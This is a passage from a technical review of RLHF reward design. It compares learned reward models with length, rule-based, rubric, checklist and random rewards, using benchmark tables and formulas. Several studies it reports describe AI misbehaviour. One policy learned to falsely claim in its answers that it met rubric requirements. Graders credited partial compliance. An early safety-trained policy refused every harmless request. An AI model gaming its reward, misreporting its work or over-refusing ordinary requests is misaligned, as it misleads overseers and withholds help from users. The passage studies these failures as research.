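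The helpfulness-only policy, which had no safety training, also had a higher F1 than the policy trained on human labels, and its F1 was within the margin of error of the rule-trained policy's. The policies differed more on a harder test of 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The share of safe answers was 69% with helpfulness only, 96% with rules and 99.8% with human labels. Compared with human labels, the rules made the policy slightly less safe but avoided most of the over-refusal.

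The first policy trained for the human baseline refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among the badly rated answers, so the reward model was trained on few examples of a refusal losing. Mu and colleagues added refusals to the badly rated answers by hand and trained again, and the table shows the result. The baseline's remaining over-refusal may therefore be due more to which answers the annotators happened to rate than to what they preferred.

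Those annotators followed detailed guidelines based on the same policy, not their own tastes. The guidelines gave a perfect refusal 7 points and disallowed content 1 point. So the experiment compared two ways of conveying one set of rules to a model, and the labels didn't convey all of the rules. When Mu and colleagues added the rules to the reward model that had learned from the human safety labels, a smaller policy model went from answering 75% of harmless requests to 92%.

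This limits what a match between written rules and a learned reward model can show. OpenAI's designers wrote the values in, so their success shows that they could state the target in about 20 graded features per kind of response. It doesn't show that the preference data contained those rules. Here the labels had failed to convey one of them, the rule about answering harmless requests, even though the annotators had it in front of them. (Evidence about the data itself has to come from work in the other direction, which extracts principles from preference datasets or rubrics from existing reward models.)

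The rules also replaced only the safety labels, which made up about 1% of the reward model's comparisons. Mu and colleagues expect rules to be harder to write for subjective qualities, such as what makes an essay good, and suggest leaving those to human labels.

Within their own area, the rules did not need precise weights. The smaller policy had an F1 of about 93 with weights set by hand and 94 with fitted weights, so most of the useful information was in the choice of propositions.

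### Letting people's choices set the weights

*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) also scored named features, but used human choices to set their weights. A language model rated every answer from 1 to 10 on 13 qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy, readability and enough detail, and length was the fourteenth feature. A Bradley–Terry model then scored each answer as a weighted sum of these features, rescaled to a common range, so it had only the 14 weights to learn.

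They tested it with best-of-16 sampling, using answers from Flan-T5-Large, a small model. Claude 2 compared each selected answer with one picked at random from the same 16. The table gives the win rates on Anthropic-HH and on SHP, a dataset of Reddit replies.

| Selector | Anthropic-HH | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| 14 features, rated by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| 14 features, rated by Flan-T5-XL | 74.2% | 58.0% |
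| "Helpfulness" alone, rated by Flan-T5-XL | 70.7% | not run |
| Learned reward model built on Flan-T5-XL | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Learned reward model trained on far more data | 82.9% | 61.9% |

On Anthropic-HH, fitting 14 weights worked much better than retraining a 3-billion-parameter network on the same choices. On SHP, the results were too close to tell which method was better. The last row suggests that the learned reward model mainly lacked data, which Go and colleagues also suspect. Flan-T5-Large's answers were also easy to improve on. When asked why Lucifer is called the "morning star", it sometimes just answered "angel".

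Having few weights made the scorer harder to exploit. Go and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with up to 256 samples per prompt. When Flan-T5-XL rated the features, the rank correlation between the scorer's average score and the gold model's was 0.93 on both Anthropic-HH and SHP. For the learned reward model, it was 0.67 on Anthropic-HH and 0.06 on SHP.

The weights come from human choices, but they also depend heavily on the grader, so they can't simply be read as a list of what people value. Changing the grader from GPT-3.5 to Flan-T5-XL moved the weight on readability from 0.18 to −0.12 and dropped helpfulness from first place to ninth. The features overlap, so one can substitute for another, and two graders may rate the same feature by different criteria.

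### Rubrics and checklists for each prompt

More recent systems use separate rules for every prompt. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model list the ways several answers of varying quality could fail, as weighted yes-or-no questions. The same model then graded new answers on each question, with help from small programs where these could check the requirement. They used the weighted scores to pick the better of two answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained that model on these pairs with DPO.

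For comparison, they had learned reward models choose between the answers, and also the 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist.

| Who chose the better answer | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting model) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model, 8B | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
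| Judge without checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge with checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The paper's title holds for the first three benchmarks, which test whether an answer meets explicit requirements. Skywork did better on the other two, which use general requests and correct for style or length. This split isn't surprising, because the first three benchmarks resemble checklists. Checklists were also worse at predicting safety preferences on RewardBench, with 71% accuracy against Skywork's 93%.

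In one example, a checklist helped a judge score Spanish translations of "Hello how are you doing?" Without the checklist, the judge gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to a string of garbled text in several languages. With it, the same judge gave the correct translation 95 and the garbled text 0.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, found a larger effect in medicine, although they did not compare rubrics with a learned reward model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics. The policy scored 23.9% when the training judge only rated answers from 1 to 10, and 35.9% when the judge also had a model-written rubric for each prompt. Rubrics written by people did about as well (34.8%). Some of the gain came from showing reference answers to the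 model that wrote the rubrics, as the score was 32.0% without them.

These rewards rely on many written rules. Gunjal and colleagues also tried one fixed list of generic criteria for all prompts, and it did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Their medical training set has about 155,000 criteria for 20,000 questions. Many of the criteria contain the answer itself, so they train the policy to give specific content, as a good reference answer would. For example, one requires the response to recommend about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours.

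Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, kept the policy and the training data fixed and replaced only the learned reward model, using a judge with 235 billion parameters instead. The judge lists the differences between two answers, writes weighted criteria about them, and scores each criterion from −2 to 2. The reward combines the weighted average of these scores with programmatic checks. The policy trained this way averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 68.4 for the one trained with the reward model. Most of the gap came from JudgeMark, a test of how well a model judges writing. On the other four benchmarks, the average lead was 1 point.

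This system still used some preference labels. The judge follows a general guideline for writing criteria, and Jia and colleagues ran an automatic search for edits to the guideline that made the judge agree better with about 2,000 human-labeled pairs. The edits raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 85.4% to 90.7%. By comparison, a Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-8B was trained on 26 million pairs. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the rubric system averaged 82.6% accuracy on four benchmarks, against 77.6% for the Skywork model. But on PPE, which tests agreement with users' preferences, the Skywork model scored 76.4% and the rubric system 73.5%, so the millions of labels may contain information about users' tastes that the guideline leaves out.

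Rules that predict preferences can also differ from the rules that experts would write. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained a small model to write rubrics from the prompt alone, then trained it further by rewarding rubrics that scored the preferred answer higher. Average pairwise accuracy rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but on instruction-following prompts, an F1 measure of agreement with experts' rubrics fell from 46.3 to 38.1. The model replaced explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, with generic qualities such as accuracy. A rubric that fits preference labels well may therefore still describe the task's requirements poorly.

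A policy can exploit rubrics, too. Liu and Wang compared their reward with other rubric systems, including Rubric-ARM, whose judge reads two answers and has no programs to check them. The policy trained with Rubric-ARM rose from 52.9 to 62.0 on Arena-Hard but fell from 72.1 to 63.4 on IFEval, because it had learned to claim that its answers met the requirements. It did so explicitly in 56 of its 541 IFEval answers, compared with one for the starting model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports related failures with weak graders, which gave credit to answers that met only part of a compound criterion or only implied what the rubric required them to state. For this reason, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) evaluates answers after training with two judges from different model families, who don't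 use the rubric, instead of relying on the rubric's score.

### Does the grader bring the preferences back in?

Most models used as graders have themselves learned from human feedback, so critics can object that written rules still rely indirectly on preference labels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that judges fine-tuned on human evaluations inherit the labellers' biases. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the judge's built-in bias as a critical challenge for automated labelling.

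The objection doesn't apply equally to every system. Mu and colleagues used an SFT model as the grader, so it had not gone through reinforcement learning on preferences. They chose it because it was more precise at labelling disallowed content. Flan-T5-XL was trained on standard language tasks, yet its ratings beat a reward model built on the same network. Neither result requires a grader trained on preferences, although human choices entered both systems elsewhere, through the helpfulness reward model or the 14 weights.

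How far written rules can replace preference labels also depends on what the grader is asked. Deciding whether an answer contains an apology takes reading skill, and graders with quite different values should agree. Not all models have that skill. The smallest of the four graders that Mu and colleagues tested got 44% of the propositions right, and the largest got 94%. But deciding whether an answer is helpful is nearly the same task as choosing the better answer. In the experiment by Go and colleagues, the helpfulness rating alone produced most of the gain achieved with all 14 features, so the gain depended mostly on the grader's general judgement.

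Experiments that hold the grader fixed show part of what written rules add. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the trained policy scored 5 points higher on FollowBench when the judge had checklists and programs, and 3.5 points higher when it had checklists alone. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the policy scored 12 points higher on HealthBench when the grader had rubrics. The grader's earlier training can't explain these gains, because it was the same with and without the written rules, but it may explain much of the performance common to both conditions.

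The objection doesn't apply to rules that a program can check. One of Liu and Wang's test prompts asks for at least 15 uses of the letter "p". Their judge ran a program that counted 16 in one answer and 13 in the other, and it chose correctly every time. Rubric-ARM's judge read both answers and always chose the wrong one.

For broad criteria such as accuracy or vivid language, the objection still applies, because the graders in the recent rubric studies were mostly chat models already trained on preferences. Comparing a grader's scores on the same rubric before and after its preference training would show how much those preferences contribute.

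## Does a match mean that the reward model learned little?

Judges have rated policies trained on length, overlap with a reference answer or written rules about as highly as policies trained with a learned reward model. These results imply that the reward model learned little beyond what the simple reward measures, and that the preference data held little else, only if three assumptions hold: the judges would notice what the simple reward leaves out, the reward rather than the starting model produced the improvement, and a more accurate reward would have trained a better policy in the same run. There is evidence against each of these assumptions.

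### Judges with the same bias

If a judge favors long answers, a policy trained on a length reward could tie with one trained on a reward model that has learned much more than length, because the judge credits both policies for length and overlooks many of their other differences.

AI judges do have a bias toward longer answers. The newer version of AlpacaEval asks GPT-4 Turbo to choose between a model's answers and a fixed set of answers, which GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. In 2024 its developers told GPT-4 Turbo to answer the same questions either concisely or at length. The concise answers won 22.9% of comparisons with the model's normal answers, and the verbose ones won 64.3%. The same model wrote both sets, so a difference in ability can't explain the gap, although some of the extra text may have been useful.

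The developers then introduced a length-controlled win rate. They fit a formula to the judge's choices, which in simplified form is

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\big(\theta + \phi\,\tanh(\Delta/s)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's advantage at equal length, $\Delta$ is the difference in length, $s$ is the typical size of that difference, and $\phi$ measures how much length affects the judge's choice. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so an enormous difference has little more effect than a large one. (The full version also accounts for the difficulty of each question.) Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate. If $\theta$ is 0.2 and the length term adds 0.6, the model wins 69% of the time, but its length-controlled win rate is 55%.

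This correction narrowed the range of win rates between the concise and verbose answers to 41.9–51.6% and raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. So the overall ranking of the models changed little, but the win rate of an unusually wordy model could change a lot.

Human voters also tend to prefer longer answers. They chose the longer one 65% of the time in the Arena votes that Chang and colleagues examined. Chatbot Arena introduced its own correction, called style control, in August 2024. Arena ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, and style control adds inputs for the differences in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Length had a much larger effect than any of the formatting features. With style held constant, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet,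 Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

Both corrections treat length as a bias to remove. If an answer is longer because it covers something the other one missed, the corrections remove part of its real advantage, so the fair comparison probably lies between the raw and corrected figures.

A judge can also prefer shorter answers. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, had an AI judge compare short Chinese essays written by a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The judge compared each pair in both orders and picked the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs where its two verdicts agreed. Training the model on 240 of these pairs with DPO cut its median essay from 237 characters to 75, although the prompt asked for about 300. A length check set in advance caught the problem before any judge compared the finished essays. Adding a small reward for imitating the preferred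 essays restored part of the length.

Judge bias can therefore enter a study through the preference labels and through the final evaluation. Kim and Seo's study relied on AI judgements for both, so bias could have affected both. Judge bias is a weaker explanation for the 2023 length-only result, where picking the longest of eight samples gained almost nothing on two of the three datasets.

### Rewards that contain no information

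In mathematics the training labels are certainly informative, because they are the correct answers. But Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that assigning rewards at random worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table combines these results with others from the first version of the paper.

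| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| An answer matching an incorrect label | 24.1 points |
| Chance | 21.4 points |
| The right format, whatever the answer | 13.8 points |

Almost three quarters of the gain required no information about which answers were right. This does not mean that the correct answers to mathematics problems contain little more information than coin flips, and a match likewise does not mean that the labels contain little information.

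The improvement had to come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues identified one such ability, which they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its solution as a computer program, without running it, and these solutions tend to be right more often than its others. Random rewards raised their share from 65% to over 90%. The same rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which come from other developers.

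It's less clear why random rewards should favour any behaviour. Every answer is equally likely to score above its group's average, so GRPO's updates should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, the rule that limits how much one update can change a probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 60% can rise to 72%, while one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. They argue that this favours whatever the model already tends to do.

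In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler explanation, that the model had already seen the test. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, Qwen's completion rate was zero.

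Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Only correct rewards gave steady gains on these. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They also noticed that the standard chat format lowered the untrained Qwen model's scores considerably, so part of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 only made up for that drop. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also questioned the starting scores in several such papers, after comparing them with official results and standardised evaluations.

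Memorisation doesn't seem to explain everything either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found gains from random rewards in QwQ-32B and in a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned to reason from another model's solutions. The Llama model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps before its training collapsed. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because the models it was derived from may also have seen MATH-500. The stronger evidence is that a smaller Qwen-Math model didn't gain, even though it may have seen the same test.

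Their evidence against the clipping explanation is stronger. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and training without it often improved the model anyway.

Chen and colleagues suggest that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less harm. Suppose $n$ of 16 sampled answers are correct. With accurate rewards, the total push towards the correct answers is $n(16-n)/16$ before GRPO rescales it, which is 4 points when half the answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Random rewards remove all of this push on average, so the loss is smaller with 14 correct answers only because the push was smaller. This helps explain why training is steadier for strong models, but it can't by itself explain why they improve.

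The newest account gives the starting model a larger role. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of its initial training. One came from the end of general training on web text. The other was trained on a further 5 billion tokens of selected material, including task-focused data. Both then learned from the same saved answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the earlier checkpoint gained an average of 0.6 or 2.9 points, depending on which checkpoint had written the saved answers, and the later one gained 4.5 or 13.7.

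Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, one run raised a checkpoint's accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. But the 68.5% comes from the best of 32 runs, and identifying that run requires checking the answers. The averages are much smaller, and they are better evidence of what random rewards do.

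These explanations are still disputed. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026) attributes the Qwen gains to memorised shortcuts that training activates. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a later review of the debate, treats the question as open and notes that the gains largely disappear on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Outside mathematics, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of logic puzzle. But in all the rival accounts, the model mostly had the ability before training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports similar evidence even for informative rewards, finding that training on checkable answers changes which outputs a model produces but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

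The same could be true of RLHF. A starting model may already be able to write both terse and thorough answers, so a reward only has to make the thorough ones more common. That takes very little information, whatever else the preference data contains. The length-only result fits this account, since the KL penalty probably helped by keeping the policy close to text that was already likely under the SFT model.

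However, each study has to measure the size of the effect. In BLEUBERI, a random reward improved the larger Qwen model by only 1 point, compared with 10.3 for BLEU, so the starting model and GRPO alone don't account for that match. The controls in the length-only study did not include a random reward. *Spurious Rewards* (ICML 2026) recommended using such rewards as a routine control and testing on several model families.

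### Accurate scorers can be slow teachers

A learned reward model can also know more than a simple reward without passing it on. Razin and colleagues' theory explains how. What limits the speed of training is reward variance, the spread of the scores among answers that the policy is likely to give:

$$\text{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two answers sampled from the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as $\text{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, averaged over prompts. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

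Here is an invented example with two scorers, both of which use the range from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Chance that the policy gives it | True quality | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | almost 0% | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Poor | 25% | 1 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Fair | 25% | 2 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Good | 25% | 3 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Very good | 25% | 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Scorer A ranks all ten pairs correctly, while Scorer B gets two wrong, for an accuracy of 80%. But nearly all of the range in A's scores separates gibberish from everything else, and the policy hardly ever writes gibberish. Over the four likely answers, the variance of A's scores is 0.0001, compared with 0.13 for B.

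With a simple form of reinforcement learning, the first small update raises the average true quality in proportion to the covariance between score and quality. This covariance is 0.0125 for A and 0.30 for B, so quality initially rises 24 times as fast with B. If training runs long enough, A will still lead to higher quality, because the answer that B scores highest is only the second best.

The comparison also depends on the algorithm. GRPO usually divides the scores in each group by their spread, which in this example would remove A's disadvantage and make its first update about a third more effective than B's. Razin and colleagues did not use this division in their main experiments, but they report that their theory's implications also hold for GRPO.

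In those experiments, variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in true reward after one pass through the data. Accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28, and an average of variance and accuracy at 0.94. The exact figures mean little because there were only seven scorers, including the one with artificially compressed scores. The scorers' order can also change with the policy, because variance depends on which answers a policy is likely to give. Two scorers that tie on one starting model may therefore not tie on another.

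One experiment shows that a reward model's accuracy can be only loosely related to how well it trains a policy. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on pairs of answers to questions from individual users, where the preferred answer met that user's needs. They then trained a small policy by PPO with each of six reward models and had an AI judge score the new answers against the users' criteria. The policy scored 0.136 before training.

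| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2, 8B | 68.5% | 0.142 |
| Skywork V2, 1B | 66.9% | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2, 3B | 66.8% | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.329 |

The least accurate reward model produced nearly the best policy, and two others made the policy worse than it had been before training. Ma and colleagues trained a policy with only half a billion parameters and no KL penalty, which probably made over-optimisation more severe than usual. Still, anyone who judged these reward models by their policies would wrongly conclude that InternLM2-1.8B had learned almost as much as InternLM2-7B. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had earlier found a negative correlation between the RewardBench scores of the top reward models and their results in training.

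Wide gaps between scores are only useful if they reflect real differences between the answers. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score several answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". One Skywork model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, though both won titles that year. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who didn't win one. A policy trained on these scores would learn to prefer some correct answers to others for no good reason.

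Viswanathan and colleagues therefore grouped answers with nearly equal scores and gave every answer in a group the same reward. They compared policies trained on the original scores with policies trained on the grouped scores in 24 settings. Grouping improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 settings and made no clear difference in the rest, although one average dropped sharply because a single run failed. Much of the fine detail in a reward model's scores may therefore be useless for training the policy, in which case a policy trained on a simple reward would be no worse for lacking that detail.

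### Where learned reward models are ahead

Comparing policies on everyday requests leaves out many of the things a reward model might know. Direct tests of scorers give a better view. RewardBench 2 asks a scorer to find the one good answer among four, in most cases for a question that a real user had asked. Malik and colleagues divided it into six domains:

- Factuality contains answers with subtle factual errors.
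- Precise instructions adds a condition such as avoiding the letter "u".
- Mathematics ranges from school problems to university ones.
- Safety tests whether a scorer favours refusals and compliance in the right places.
- Focus pairs a good answer with answers to a slightly different question.
- Ties has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and penalises a scorer for strong preferences among them.

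The table gives results for two generations of Skywork reward models and for two chat models acting as judges.

| Scorer | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
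| Skywork V1, Llama 8B | 69.9 | 42.5 | 62.8 | 93.3 | 96.2 | 74.1 | 73.1 |

In June 2026, Viswanathan and colleagues still gave 84% as the top score. Random guessing would score 25% in every domain except Ties. A given score is harder to reach than the same pairwise accuracy, because the good answer has to beat three others instead of one. If a scorer's mistakes were independent, 77.6% in mathematics would correspond to ranking about 92% of pairs correctly.

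A reward based on length or relevance should do little better than guessing in mathematics, as Kim and Seo's formula did on the reasoning part of the original RewardBench. The exception is precise instructions, where programs checked which answers met the conditions. A few lines of code could therefore get nearly everything right in this domain, where the best reward model scores 66%.

These scores don't prove that the knowledge came from preference data. A reward model starts as a language model that already contains some mathematical knowledge, and training on preference pairs may only have led it to use that knowledge when scoring. The data does matter, though. Both Skywork models in the table are built on Llama models of the same size, but the newer one was trained on many more preference pairs and scores 11 points higher.

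*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates substance from style more carefully. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, both good and bad, so that a scorer couldn't succeed by recognising the better model's style. One pair differs only in whether Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum "superposition" (correct) or "entanglement" (wrong). A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

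Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Liu and colleagues compare every version of the good answer with every version of the bad one. In "easy" comparisons the good answer has the more elaborate style, in "normal" ones both answers have the same style, and in "hard" ones the bad answer has the more elaborate style. One of the strongest reward models in 2024, from the first Skywork series, averaged about 70% accuracy overall but only 46.6% on hard comparisons.

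That is worse than guessing, and Liu and colleagues present it as evidence of a serious style bias. The result also shows that the reward model had learned much more than length. In the chat questions, detailed answers are about nine times as long as concise ones, so a rule that always picks the longer answer would get almost every easy comparison right and almost every hard one wrong, except perhaps where the two styles differ only in formatting. These scores are two years old, and tests by Fein and colleagues suggest that the direction of the bias has since changed, with newer reward models marking correct answers down for being verbose.

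### What surface features miss

Ma and colleagues tested whether reward models were responding to particular wording. They had a language model rewrite every answer in their benchmark with different vocabulary and sentence structure but the same meaning. The accuracy of six reward models changed by −2.1 to +0.8 points, within the margin of error of about 3 points.

Reward models therefore don't depend on the exact words, at least on this benchmark. But rewriting can leave an answer's length, organisation and level of detail largely unchanged, so the test doesn't rule out that the models rely on those surface features. The average can also stay the same while individual verdicts change in both directions. And at least one model was 68.5% accurate in the main experiment but only 62.0% accurate in this test before rewriting, a larger difference than any that the rewriting caused.

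In the same study, Ma and colleagues trained simple classifiers to pick the preferred answer from style alone. One used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and was right 61% to 65% of the time. The reward models scored between 60% and 68% in the rewriting test. The classifiers had an advantage because they had trained on pairs from the same benchmark, but the result shows that a scorer with no access to an answer's content can come close to a reward model on some data.

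As part of a November 2026 study, Qian tried to turn surface features into a usable reward. The reward scored Chinese essays by how far they differed from human writing on 18 measurable features, including repetition, varied vocabulary, stock phrases and blank lines. Qian used a Bradley–Terry model to fit the weights to 182 of an AI judge's choices, after the judge had passed a check on 16 pairs with known answers. On prompts left out of the fitting, the score separated preferred from rejected essays with an AUC of 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This passed a threshold that Qian had set beforehand.

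The reward then failed its final test. On eight new prompts, the judge preferred the reward's highest-scoring essays to its lowest-scoring ones 62.5% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 39% to 84%, which includes 50%. The judge also had no preference between essays chosen by this reward and essays chosen by an earlier one based on speech rhythm. The judge's stated reasons often concerned coherence or factual correctness, which none of the reward's 18 features measured.

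By contrast, a policy trained directly on 89 of the judge's choices, without features, won 83% of comparisons with its starting model (with an uncertainty range of 71% to 94%). It's plausible that the choices contained information the features missed. But the two tests measured different things, and eight prompts are too few to show that the formula was useless. The study also used only one small model, one kind of essay and one judge.

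### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would train policies from at least two model families with four rewards: the learned reward model, the simple reward, a random number, and a second reward model trained on the same pairs with shuffled labels. The shuffled-label model is a stricter control than random numbers because it always gives the same answer the same score, so a policy can learn to raise that score. Its scores still contain no information about people's choices.

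For each prompt, the experimenters would convert the four rewards to the same set of values, so that answers with the same rank received the same reward from every scorer. The scorers would then differ only in how they rank the answers. Training would continue well past the first peak in quality. People, and AI judges from several developers, would regularly compare the policies directly, partly on answers of equal length and format. The prompts would include mathematics, factual questions and unsafe requests, and programs or experts would check the results where possible.

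| Explanation for the match | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| The judges share the simple reward's bias | The learned reward model wins when the answers have equal length and format, or when experts check them |
| The starting model supplies the quality | The random and shuffled-label rewards do about as well as the other two |
| The learned scores have too little spread | The learned reward model wins once all the rewards have the same spread |
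| The everyday prompts were too easy | The learned reward model wins only on mathematics, facts and safety |
| The preference data holds little more than the simple reward | The two tie throughout, and both beat the controls |

The experiment would have to be larger than most of those so far. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a policy that wins 53% of direct comparisons, it would need about 2,200 comparisons. The studies of length and BLEU used between 80 and about 800 prompts per test.

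A tie throughout would not show whether the reward model had failed to learn something in the data. A check that takes less compute, and no policy training, is to train a reward model on some of the preference pairs in which both answers earn the same simple reward, then test it on the rest of those pairs. The simple reward can do no better than 50% on them, so any higher accuracy must come from other information in the labels. Singhal and colleagues ran a similar check by balancing the Stack data by length, and their reward model still predicted 62% of the choices.

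## How few readable features predict people's choices?

Training experiments reveal what preference data contains only indirectly, through a trained policy's answers. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied the data directly. They tested how well a few human-readable features, such as "uses lists" or "refuses the request", predict which answer people chose in seven preference datasets.

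A dataset's measurable preferences are the ways its paired answers differ, and its expressed preferences are the differences that predict people's choices. If the two answers in each pair are both secular or both religious, the labels can't show which view people prefer, no matter how many people vote.

### From two answers to 32 features

First, an embedding model from OpenAI turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, and Movva and colleagues subtract one list from the other. The result carries information about how the answers differ, but no single number in it has an obvious meaning. They therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a much shorter description in which most entries are zero. The description has 32 entries, called features, and on average only four are nonzero for a given pair. A feature is positive when the first answer has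 more of something and negative when the second does. The autoencoder isn't trained on the labels, so the method so far covers only measurable preferences.

Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description of how the answers differ. A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if the results correlate with the feature's actual values. Between 16 and 31 features per dataset passed this check.

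The last step brings in the labels. For each feature $j$, they fit

$$P(\text{first answer preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's value, $\ell$ is the difference in word count and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Because length has its own term, $\beta_j$ shows what the feature adds among pairs with the same difference in length. Movva and colleagues convert it into a change in win rate, which is easier to read. Each regression contains only one feature, so two related features can both get credit for the same choices, and their effects don't add up.

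The prediction test combines the features into one score. Suppose the first of two answers has more bullet points than the second (+1.2) and hedges less (−0.8), and the fitted weights are 0.4 for bullet points and −0.3 for hedging. The score is (1.2 × 0.4) + (−0.8 × −0.3) = 0.72, which gives the first answer a 67% chance of being chosen.

### How much the features predict

Movva and colleagues measure prediction by AUC, the chance that the scorer gives a higher score to a random pair in which people preferred the first answer than to a random pair in which they preferred the second. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If three pairs of the first kind score 2.0, 0.5 and −0.3, and two of the second kind score 0.1 and −1.0, the pair of the first kind scores higher in five of the six comparisons, so the AUC is 0.83.

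As a benchmark, they fine-tuned a reward model with 3 billion parameters on each dataset. They report these comparisons for five of the seven.

| Dataset | Features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
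| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| Anthropic-HH | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

Chatbot Arena is now called LMArena. PRISM and Community Alignment asked people from several countries to start conversations about values. The Reddit data consists of replies and their upvotes.

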